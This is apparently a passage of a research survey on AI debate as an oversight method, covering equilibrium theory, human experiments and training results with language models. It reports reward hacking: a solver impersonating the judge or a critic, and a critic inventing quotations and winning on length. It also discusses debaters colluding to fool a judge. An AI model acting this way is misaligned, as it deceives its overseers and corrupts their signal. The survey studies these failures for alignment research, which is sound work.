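The jurors in *You All Need to Hear This* have no reputations to protect and believe whatever their evidence supports. They are choosing between two options, and *ℓ* of the *m* pieces of evidence, more than half, favour the better one. Each juror starts with *k* pieces drawn at random and votes for the option that more of them favour. The jurors on the losing side then disclose all their evidence for their option, every juror takes it into account, and all of them vote again. This repeats until the vote is unanimous or the losing side has nothing new to disclose.

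Jurors on the winning side stay silent, since they see nothing to correct, and their silence can lead the jury to choose the worse option. Suppose five pieces of evidence favour building a park and four favour a highway. Two jurors each hold two pieces for the park and one for the highway, while the third holds one for the park and two for the highway. The first vote is two to one for the park. The third juror then discloses both pieces for the highway, which are new to the others. Each of them now knows of three pieces for the highway and two for the park, so they change sides. The jury is now unanimous for the highway, and the evidence for the park stays private because no juror still favours the park.

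The main theorem covers very large juries in which *k* is odd. The table applies it to 100 pieces of evidence, 60 of which favour the park.

| Pieces each juror starts with | Vote before discussion | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 39 | right | wrong and unanimous | discussion has ended |
| 41 to 63 | right | wrong | right and unanimous |
| 69 to 79 | right | right but divided | discussion has ended |
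| 81 or more | right and unanimous | no discussion | no discussion |

In every row the park wins the first vote. In all but the last, the minority who prefer the highway then disclose all 40 pieces for it. If jurors started with 39 pieces or fewer, none can hold 40 for the park, so everyone switches to the highway. If they started with between 41 and 63, a few hold more than 40 for the park. These few are now the losing side, so they disclose all 60 pieces for the park and win everyone back. If jurors started with 69 or more, most hold so much evidence for the park that they still prefer it, although some highway supporters remain unconvinced.

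In general, the final majority is almost certain to be wrong if *k* ≤ *m* − *ℓ*. It is almost certain to be right for larger *k*, except in a narrow band between *m*(*m* − *ℓ* − 1)/*ℓ* and *m*(*m* − *ℓ* + 1)/*ℓ*, which the theorem does not cover. Discussion almost certainly ends within two rounds.

Lasting dissent is a better sign of truth here than unanimity. In the table, every jury that ends divided has reached the right answer, while a unanimous jury may be right or wrong. Discussion does harm in the first row, where a simple vote would have been right. That row may be the realistic one, since few people look at as much as two-fifths of all the evidence on a question before forming an opinion.

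Simulations suggest that a group can be more likely to choose the better option when evidence for it is somewhat harder to find. Its supporters then tend to start in the minority, so they speak first and usually win the others over, even when *k* is small.

The jurors in *You All Need to Hear This* are not strategic, and they never reject evidence that they hear. A strategic park supporter who foresaw the reversal would disclose evidence while their side was still winning, which would often prevent the reversal. A strategic highway supporter who learned that the park was better might keep quiet.

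### Points for giving in

Rules can also reward agreement directly. In Sornwanee's setup, the human shares a reward among the agents on the winning side. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on AI debate, Abram Demski proposes a scoring rule under which a losing player does better by conceding than by continuing to argue.

One AI opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, a human judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing further will be said against it. If the judge decides that it does, the player who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A player who concedes or fails to convince the judge gets 0. The points add up over the debate, which may end at random after any turn.

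In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill, and the first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the finder may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI's score is −2 and the second's is 1. The first AI answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the finder's colleagues avoid doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, both scores become −1, and the second AI concedes.

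Demski assumes that every bad argument has a rebuttal that the judge would accept. Suppose an honest argument has beaten a player who could still give a false but convincing reply. With probability *p* the debate ends right after the reply, and otherwise the opponent refutes it. On average, the reply earns

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is negative if *p* is below one half, so conceding is better. If a defeat cost only 1 point, the reply would earn *p* on average and would always be worth trying. With the larger penalty and a small enough *p*, there is an equilibrium in which both players are honest. The first gives a sound answer, and the second concedes immediately.

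The same rules allow a dishonest equilibrium that looks the same from outside. Suppose the first player gives a false answer and has a convincing false reply to any honest objection. The second player would gain 1 point by objecting and then probably lose 2, so they concede immediately. Each successful rebuttal also lowers the players' combined score by 1 point, so both gain if they don't challenge each other's claims. Vojtěch Kovařík had argued for zero-sum payoffs because other payoffs can create this kind of shared interest.

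Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned the scoring in an exchange below the essay. Demski favored it because, under zero-sum scoring, a beaten player has nothing to lose by continuing to argue and may win by getting the last word. Shah replied that this depends on whether honest arguments can always be answered. If an honest player eventually makes a point that has no convincing false reply, honesty wins under zero-sum scoring too. If every argument has a convincing rebuttal, even the honest ones, nothing in the game distinguishes honest play from dishonest play, so no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium.

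Demski conceded that the new scoring helps only under rather strange assumptions, which make debate look doomed anyway. He added a note to the essay that it gives little reason to prefer the scoring. Shah had argued that Demski's assumptions imply a version of factored cognition, the hypothesis that every correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a human can check one by one. Demski countered with the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The correct answer may be fish, but no argument could now establish it. Shah agreed that debate would not find this answer, and accepted that the discussion had little to do with factored cognition.

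Demski still hoped that convincing lies would be harder to find than honest rebuttals, so that training might settle on honesty before the models learned to lie well. Even then, the dishonest equilibrium would remain. Demski admitted that the assumptions behind this hope would be hard to establish.

### Debaters who would rather not argue

Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, consider people who find it costly to give way. Two debaters start with random opinions on three propositions, each of which is true or false. There are therefore eight possible sets of opinions, one of which is entirely true. A debater's payoff is

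*u* = *w* · *v* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true opinions the debater holds at the end and *d* is the number of times they changed an opinion. The weight *w* measures how much they care about truth. With *w* = 2.5, a debater would accept two changes of mind to gain one true opinion, but not three. These debaters are not self-interested in the sense used elsewhere in this debate literature, because they don't mind whose position prevails.

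An argument rules out some sets of opinions. For example, the argument "If the canvas is old and the signature is genuine, the master painted the picture" rules out accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion. Anyone who holds that combination moves to the nearest set of opinions that is still possible. In the basic model, no argument rules out the truth.

The debaters choose among seventeen strategies. One is to refuse to debate. The other sixteen specify whose beliefs the arguments start from and whose beliefs they support or attack. Handfield and colleagues call a strategy bold if every argument refutes somebody's current position, which may be the speaker's own. Conservative strategies always leave at least one debater undisturbed, and compromising strategies mix the two debaters' beliefs in a way that can force a change of mind.

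When each argument leaves an 80% chance that the debate continues, the pure-strategy equilibria are:

| Weight on truth | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | both refuse, or one refuses and the other is conservative |
| 3.5 or 4.5 | both refuse, or one is bold and the other compromising |
| 9.5 | both refuse, or both are bold |

It is always an equilibrium for both debaters to refuse, because one refusal ends the debate whatever the other person does. At a weight of 2.5, nobody argues in any equilibrium. The debaters keep their random opinions, half of which are true on average, so their accuracy is 0.5. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both would be better off if they each used a suitable compromising strategy, but each would then gain by switching to a conservative one.

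When debaters care moderately about truth, one does most of the testing of opinions, while the other benefits and changes their mind less. Two bold debaters who care a lot about truth keep arguing until only the true set of opinions is left, unless the debate ends first.

Caring more about truth does not always make the debaters more accurate. At levels of concern for truth between those where they refuse to argue and those where they argue freely, the only equilibria that involve arguing are ones where debaters choose randomly among strategies. Each debater must choose with probabilities that keep the other indifferent between strategies. If the other cares more about truth, this requires using unhelpful strategies more often, which lowers accuracy. When arguments sometimes rule out the truth by mistake, debaters also need to care more about truth before they will argue at all, and refusal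 becomes much more common.

An observer should therefore not infer too much from lasting disagreement. Two people may keep disagreeing because the question is hard, or because neither cares enough about the answer to risk changing their mind.

### How groups of AI models come to agree

AI models that debate one another tend to have the opposite problem, since they agree very readily. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on 2,400 questions, in groups of three copies of the same model. Each copy first answered alone. It then read the others' answers and reasoning and answered again, usually for three rounds and on some questions for twelve. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing one another's.

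The copies received no reward for getting a position adopted, so the experiment doesn't test the equilibrium theories. It does show how much agreement can arise when no participant gains from agreeing.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially divided groups that are unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same without communication | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
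| Two-to-one splits that become unanimous in debate and end on the initial plurality's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Rise in unanimous wrong answers due to three rounds of debate, in percentage points | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

After three rounds, Llama groups unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 19.2% of questions with debate and 11.8% without communication. For Qwen groups, the figures were 9.8% and 6.6%. When most of a Qwen group started with a wrong answer, the whole group ended on that answer 76% of the time with debate and 54% of the time when the copies worked alone.

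Correctness does not explain why groups settled on their most common initial answer. In Qwen groups that became unanimous, that answer prevailed equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong. In Llama groups, it prevailed in 64% of the cases that ended right and 80% of those that ended wrong, so groups that overturned it were, if anything, more likely to be right than groups that kept it.

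Debate made the groups slightly more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen and by 1.2 points for Gemma, while Llama's gain of half a point could be due to chance. But Qwen's unanimous answers were wrong more often after debate, about 14% of the time compared with 11% without communication. After twelve rounds of debate, 99.3% of all Qwen groups agreed, and 13.7% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Without communication, 83.6% agreed, and 8.8% agreed on a wrong answer. The 14% and 11% figures are rough because Batra and colleagues could identify wrong answers only on questions with a reference answer.

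The copies' written reasons are also a poor guide to why they agreed, because the copies had often decided before writing them. Batra and colleagues made copies that were about to change their answers respond before writing any reasoning. In debate, 65% of Qwen's changes were already settled at that point, compared with 22% when a copy was reconsidering alone. The copies did still respond to the reasoning they read, which accounted for about 69% of the other copies' influence on Qwen.

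To measure how much evidence a group's agreement contains, Batra and colleagues estimated the number of independent voters to which three copies were equivalent:

*n*ₑ = 3/(1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. The result is 3 if the copies err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced it to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for copies that worked alone. After a long debate, three matching answers were worth little more than one.

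## Do people and AI models play these games as the theory says?

The AI copies in that experiment had nothing to win. Equilibrium theories describe players who have something to win, find their best replies, and predict everyone else's. There are reasons to doubt that real debaters find and predict these replies, even before looking at how they behave.

### Finding the right move can be hard

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* considers two players who each hold private pieces of reasoning and choose which pieces to reveal at each turn. If everything were public, either player could work out whether the claim stands, and the debate would take one move. When the reasoning is private, neither revealing everything nor revealing as little as possible is a safe rule.

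A player who reveals too much can give the opponent new grounds for attack. In an example the paper borrows from earlier work, a murder suspect whose ID card was found near the scene says someone had stolen it. He later adds that he was at a certain facility at the time. Nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the prosecutor can now attack the story about the theft.

A player can also lose by revealing too little. Suppose an employee claims a bonus because she met her sales target. Her employer replies that she took long leave that year and that nobody who did so gets a bonus. If she had also shown timesheets that recorded no leave, the leave would have been in dispute. The paper uses a sceptical logic, which draws no conclusion when two arguments conflict, so the employer's reply would have failed.

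A player with 30 private pieces of reasoning has more than a billion possible selections (2³⁰). Checking one selection is quick, but the paper proves that deciding whether any selection succeeds is NP-complete. This result concerns the hardest cases, which a debater may rarely meet, but it means we can't assume that a clever debater will find the best move.

Lechner and colleagues think the same applies to superhuman AI. They suspect that systems that appear to solve NP-hard problems, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, have learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. They conclude that a theory of AI debate should study what debaters can learn.

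### Learning what persuades the judge

In their model, the debaters face a long series of questions, each with two possible answers. Every round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, and the first debater, the Proposer, picks an answer.
2. The Proposer and the second debater, the Responder, take turns to give *n* arguments each, one for the answer and the other against it.
3. The judge announces which answer the debate supports.

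The debaters never see the true answers. They also don't know how the judge decides, only that the judge is one of a set *V* of possible judges. For each judge in *V*, the Proposer can make an irrefutable case for the true answer to any question and for no other answer. A Proposer who knew the judge could therefore always tell the truth and win, as in Irving and colleagues' proof. A Proposer who doesn't know the judge has to learn by trial and error, and Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers result.

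They first suppose that the two debaters cooperate to keep this number low and do not randomise. The smallest number of mistakes that the debaters can guarantee is then exactly

DLdim(*V*, *n*) = sup_*T* min_*q* max_*h* *m*(*h*, *q*),

which they call the debate learning dimension. *T* is a tree of possible histories, in which the debaters choose the branches and the environment chooses the questions and verdicts. *q* is one path through the tree, and *h* is a full set of answers that the verdicts along *q* have not ruled out. *m*(*h*, *q*) counts the proposals on the path that would be wrong if *h* were true. The debaters have to consider every such *h* because nobody ever tells them which of their proposals were mistakes.

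With opposed debaters, it matters exactly what each one tries to minimise. In one of the paper's examples, the debaters face the same question repeatedly. Each time, the Proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. The strong argument yields the true answer whatever the Responder does, while the weak one lets the Responder decide the verdict. The Proposer sticks with any combination that wins. If the Responder attacks every time, the Proposer is wrong at most 1.5 times on average, however many rounds they play.

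Suppose each debater only minimises its worst-case losses. In the worst case the Responder loses every round whatever it does, so letting everything pass counts as optimal play. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the weak argument. If it does, it wins, never changes its answer, and is wrong in every round. Over 100 rounds, this alone makes the average number of mistakes at least 25.

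Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging debaters by regret, the number of rounds they lost but could have won. The number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. A Proposer with an irrefutable case has the true answer, so mistakes can happen only in rounds where the Proposer's case can be refuted, and the loser of any such round could have won it.

They also give a case in which opposed debaters who minimise worst-case regret are wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. They take this as a reason to explore cooperation in training. But the result depends on a lenient standard of good play. The case combines one easy question, on which the judge is right whatever anyone argues, with many hard ones, on which the Proposer knows the answer but must guess which argument will work. The Proposer can lose half its rounds on the hard questions,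 so a Proposer who keeps guessing at random on the easy question still meets the worst-case standard. A Proposer who remembered the judge's first verdict on the easy question would also meet the standard, and would be wrong at most once.

The results on unreliable judges are more worrying. A learner that sees the answers directly, *k* of them false, can keep its mistakes close to *k* over a long series. In a debate, *k* false verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times the debate learning dimension. For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues give a strategy whose number of mistakes is on average at most 16 times that product.

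Two earlier papers, by Chen and colleagues (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2025), are more encouraging. They treat the debate as a fixed table of payoffs and give each debater a procedure for searching the table, since it is too large to list. With that help, the debaters' average play approaches an equilibrium. But average play can approach an equilibrium even while the players' strategies cycle forever, as can happen in rock, paper, scissors. A developer has to deploy one final model, which may not play the equilibrium strategy. The complexity result suggests that a good search procedure may also be hard to find.

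### People in a laboratory

Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, tested a much simpler game on 165 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They played 20 rounds for money in changing groups of three, each with two senders and a receiver. One sender's number was 0 and the other's was 10, and each wanted the receiver to choose their number. The receiver also had a true number, equally likely to be 0 or 10, which none of the three knew. Each sender could send their own number or an empty message. If a message matched the receiver's true number, the receiver saw it. Otherwise, the receiver learned only that it didn't match. The receiver then chose a whole number from 0 to 10, and each player earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between that choice and their own number.

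If both senders stay silent, the receiver does best to choose 5, and everyone earns 75. A receiver who learns their true number will choose it and earn 100, while one sender earns 100 and the other nothing. The senders then average 50, so together they earn more if the receiver learns nothing.

The experiment had four versions. The senders either spoke simultaneously or took turns, with a chance to reply, and the receiver either knew or didn't know which sender had sent an unmatched message. A receiver who knew could infer their true number, because an unmatched message from the 0 sender means that the number is 10.

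When the senders spoke simultaneously and the receiver did not know who had sent what, a sender's average earnings were, in theory:

| | Other sender speaks | Other sender is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | 50 | 87.5 |
| Stay silent | 37.5 | 75 |

A sender earns more by speaking in both columns, but both senders would earn more if neither spoke than if both did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the other three versions, the theory predicts silence. If the receiver knows who sent a message, one message reveals the true number whether it matches or not, so speaking earns 50 instead of 75. If the senders take turns, a sender whose message doesn't match can expect the opponent to reply and persuade the receiver, so speaking again earns 50.

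| Version | Predicted to speak | Spoke in rounds 1–5 | Spoke in rounds 16–20 | Receiver could learn the number, rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sender unknown | 100% | 68.8% | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| In turn, sender unknown | 0% | 51.3% | 20.0% | 42.5% |
| Simultaneous, sender known | 0% | 51.0% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| In turn, sender known | 0% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 38.3% |

For the versions where senders take turns, the table counts only the first sender's opening move. In all three versions where the theory predicts silence, about half the senders spoke at first, and most learned not to. Replies fitted the theory from the start. The second sender replied 90% of the time when the first sender's message had not matched and the receiver did not know who had sent it, but only 12% of the time when the message had matched and a reply was pointless.

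The clearest departure from the theory is in the first row, where a third of the messages were empty and experience made no difference. Dickson and colleagues attribute this mainly to fairness, since many participants wrote afterwards that they had wanted everyone to earn 75. One wrote, "I chose my false sense of moral superiority over 25 extra tokens." Receivers were generous too. Those who had seen a matching message chose their true number only 82% of the time, and many of the rest chose a number closer to the middle, which cost them little and helped the losing sender a lot.

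So these players mostly reasoned as the theory assumes, but some wanted something other than money. The evidence about their reasoning is limited, because the game only required them to foresee one reply, while Chung and Duggan's spouses have to work backwards from the end of a whole debate. Dickson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which some people learned nothing from arguments that left them unconvinced. They didn't expect others to learn from such arguments either, so they spoke too much.

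The experiment also suggests that a right of reply doesn't always help the receiver. When the receiver did not know who had sent what, the chance to reply made debates less informative by the end because it discouraged senders from speaking. Replying in turn works better than speaking at the same time in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, but the friends in that model know which reports they hold and want only to win. The senders in the experiment don't know whom the receiver will side with, and their payoffs make a guaranteed compromise worth more to them than a 50-50 gamble.

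### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Experiments with AI models address two separate questions. The first is whether models rewarded for winning settle on strategies that neither side can improve on. The second is whether a judge decides more accurately after hearing a debate. If the experimenter assigns one debater the true answer and the other a false one, the results help answer the second question but provide little evidence about what a debater would choose to defend.

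In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, where the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator assigns them probabilities. The debates were about reading-comprehension questions on long passages. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and stronger commercial models checked the final subclaims. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, and the estimator learned from every batch of debates while the prover learned from every fifth batch.

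Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model its probabilities were close to one half. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one needed four days for 120 rounds.

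Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies, but their measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned, and so did not converge on any strategy. A standard measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. The training also differed from the game in the theory, because the estimator learned directly from the checkers' verdicts on subclaims, which the theoretical protocol would not provide. Guan and Hou say that the result does not refute prover-estimator debate. They still call the failure structural, which is hard to establish with models this small and debates this shallow.

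Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind had far more success with a simpler game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, never in training.

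In a comparison run, Alice trained without Bob. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising, so she was learning to fool the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training Alice alone.

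Slower training may explain part of the contrast. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks. But slower training is unlikely to explain all of it. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, debate held up better if Alice could reply to Bob's critique.

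In their closest test of equilibrium, the researchers matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice kept improving for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither gained consistently on the other, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

This is the best evidence so far that debate training can stabilise, but a Nash equilibrium also requires that neither player has a better strategy, even among those that training never tried. Bob almost certainly had one. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited him to 150 words. This limit changes the rules, so the players may be close to an equilibrium of the restricted game, but stability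 there is not evidence of stability in the unrestricted game.

Bob did not become honest either. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded and behaved like a Bob instructed to attack. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. His payoff rewards this behaviour, since he earns nothing by agreeing with a solution that the judge accepts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept that he may lie, because the developer will keep only Alice's first answer.

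That is a narrower aim than having both debaters play honestly, and it relies more on the judge. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob learned this only slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when he acted as the judge. As Lechner and colleagues assume, knowing the truth is a separate skill from knowing what persuades a particular judge.

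According to Kenton and colleagues, when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, the solutions improved, but the critic also learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such behaviour unless the rules restrict the players.

### Searching for good replies without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same kind of game without training a model in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The group sampled many moves and favoured those that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, over 50,000 texts in all. A weaker open-weight model judged the resulting debates.

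In the ideal game, the proposer would pick the solution that survives its strongest critique:

max_*a* min_*c* *J*(*a*, *c*),

where *J* is the judge's confidence in solution *a* after reading critique *c*. The experiment approaches this by drawing *n* samples and keeping the best. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), this selects the one ranked *r* with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

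With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite comes up 18% of the time instead of 2%.

The main results cover 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Using the best of ten critiques instead of the critic's first made no significant difference. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

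If this held generally, having an opponent would matter more than reaching the equilibrium, since an ordinary critique would be enough even if it were not a best reply. Arcadia Alignment does not conclude this, because its method cannot detect small effects and the questions may have been too easy to need a better critic. Sampling also finds only moves that the model already makes fairly often, whereas training can gradually build up new ones, which may include impersonating the judge.

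### Do debates make judges more accurate?

Most experiments on AI debate test whether debate helps the judge, not whether the debaters play an equilibrium. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers. The judge could see only the passages the debaters chose to reveal. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants produced no such gain. The judge was also more accurate when the debaters were better at winning.

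This supports Irving and colleagues' premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying, at least when the judge can't see the text. It doesn't show that a debater would choose the truth, because the experiment assigned the positions and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Even with a 4-point gain, the false answer could still be the better one to defend on many questions.

Kenton and colleagues note that early experiments with human debaters and judges found no significant benefit from debate, while later ones found a benefit when the debaters were strong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage the debaters see. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters quoting useful text rather than exposing lies.

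Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

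| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

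In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. So some judges could check a claim, like the judge in Li and colleagues' protocol, while others took arguments at face value, like Sornwanee's human. With only five pairs of models, this pattern is plausible but not established.

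The critic in this experiment could agree with the proposer, and both could win. A reader objected that this was a grader with assistance, not a contest, and *When does debate help a weak judge*, a discussion of the same experiments, conceded that the debates were not adversarial. The gains show the value of a second opinion but are little evidence of the value of rivalry. Rebuttals added almost nothing, although they might still matter in training.

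*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a small experiment on images, suggests that an opponent helps by stopping the AI from exploiting the judge's quirks. The opponent did not seem to guide the weak judge to a decisive fact, which is how the theory says an opponent should help. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. But debate did barely better than averaging the same judge's opinions over random parts of the image. When the judge also learned during the experiment, debate lost its advantage over consultancy.

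### What a safety case would need

Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving set out in 2025 how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Such an argument, with its evidence and assumptions, is called a safety case. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises theirs in two steps:

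- Debate gives the right reward if three other conditions hold. Training must explore enough of the possible strategies, the protocol must have a solution to obfuscated arguments, and the human input must be good.
- Continued training during use then keeps the system's behaviour close enough to what the reward favours, in settings where the stakes are low.

The first step needs training to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain more than some small amount ε by changing strategy. Honesty follows only if lying would reduce a debater's payoff by more than ε. In some protocols the reduction is very small. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, the honest player's advantage was less than a thousandth of the stake in the final round. Training could come very close to equilibrium by ordinary standards, and the debater could still lie. Comparing neighbouring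 versions of a model, as Kenton and colleagues did, is unlikely to reveal differences that small.

Their results make the convergence assumption more believable. A capable model trained against itself without collapsing or visibly cycling, and the solutions it wrote as Alice became more accurate. There is much less evidence on the other conditions. The gap between Bob's limited and unlimited play shows that exploration and the rules can change the result completely. Guan and Hou worked on a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, but their tests included no such arguments, and their models failed to learn even without them. All these training experiments used AI judges on questions with known answers, whereas a developer would need debate most for questions whose answers are unknown. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive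 nonsense on such questions.

Elasky and colleagues say they tested only whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal, which is a narrower requirement of the safety case. Their mixed results suggest that a developer should check this for each pairing of debater and judge. Even if debate improved the signal for every pairing, that would not be enough, because a signal that is accurate on today's arguments may fail once a model has trained against it for long enough, as it did when Alice trained without Bob.

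The safety case also depends on the debaters playing to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They plan to begin with models that don't collude and train them in a way that gives them no reason to start. One of the DeepMind experiments offers some support. When researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training for reward overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, though, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. They have not yet tried it on a model that acquired a preference for misleading during training, which is the kind of player Sornwanee's theory describes.
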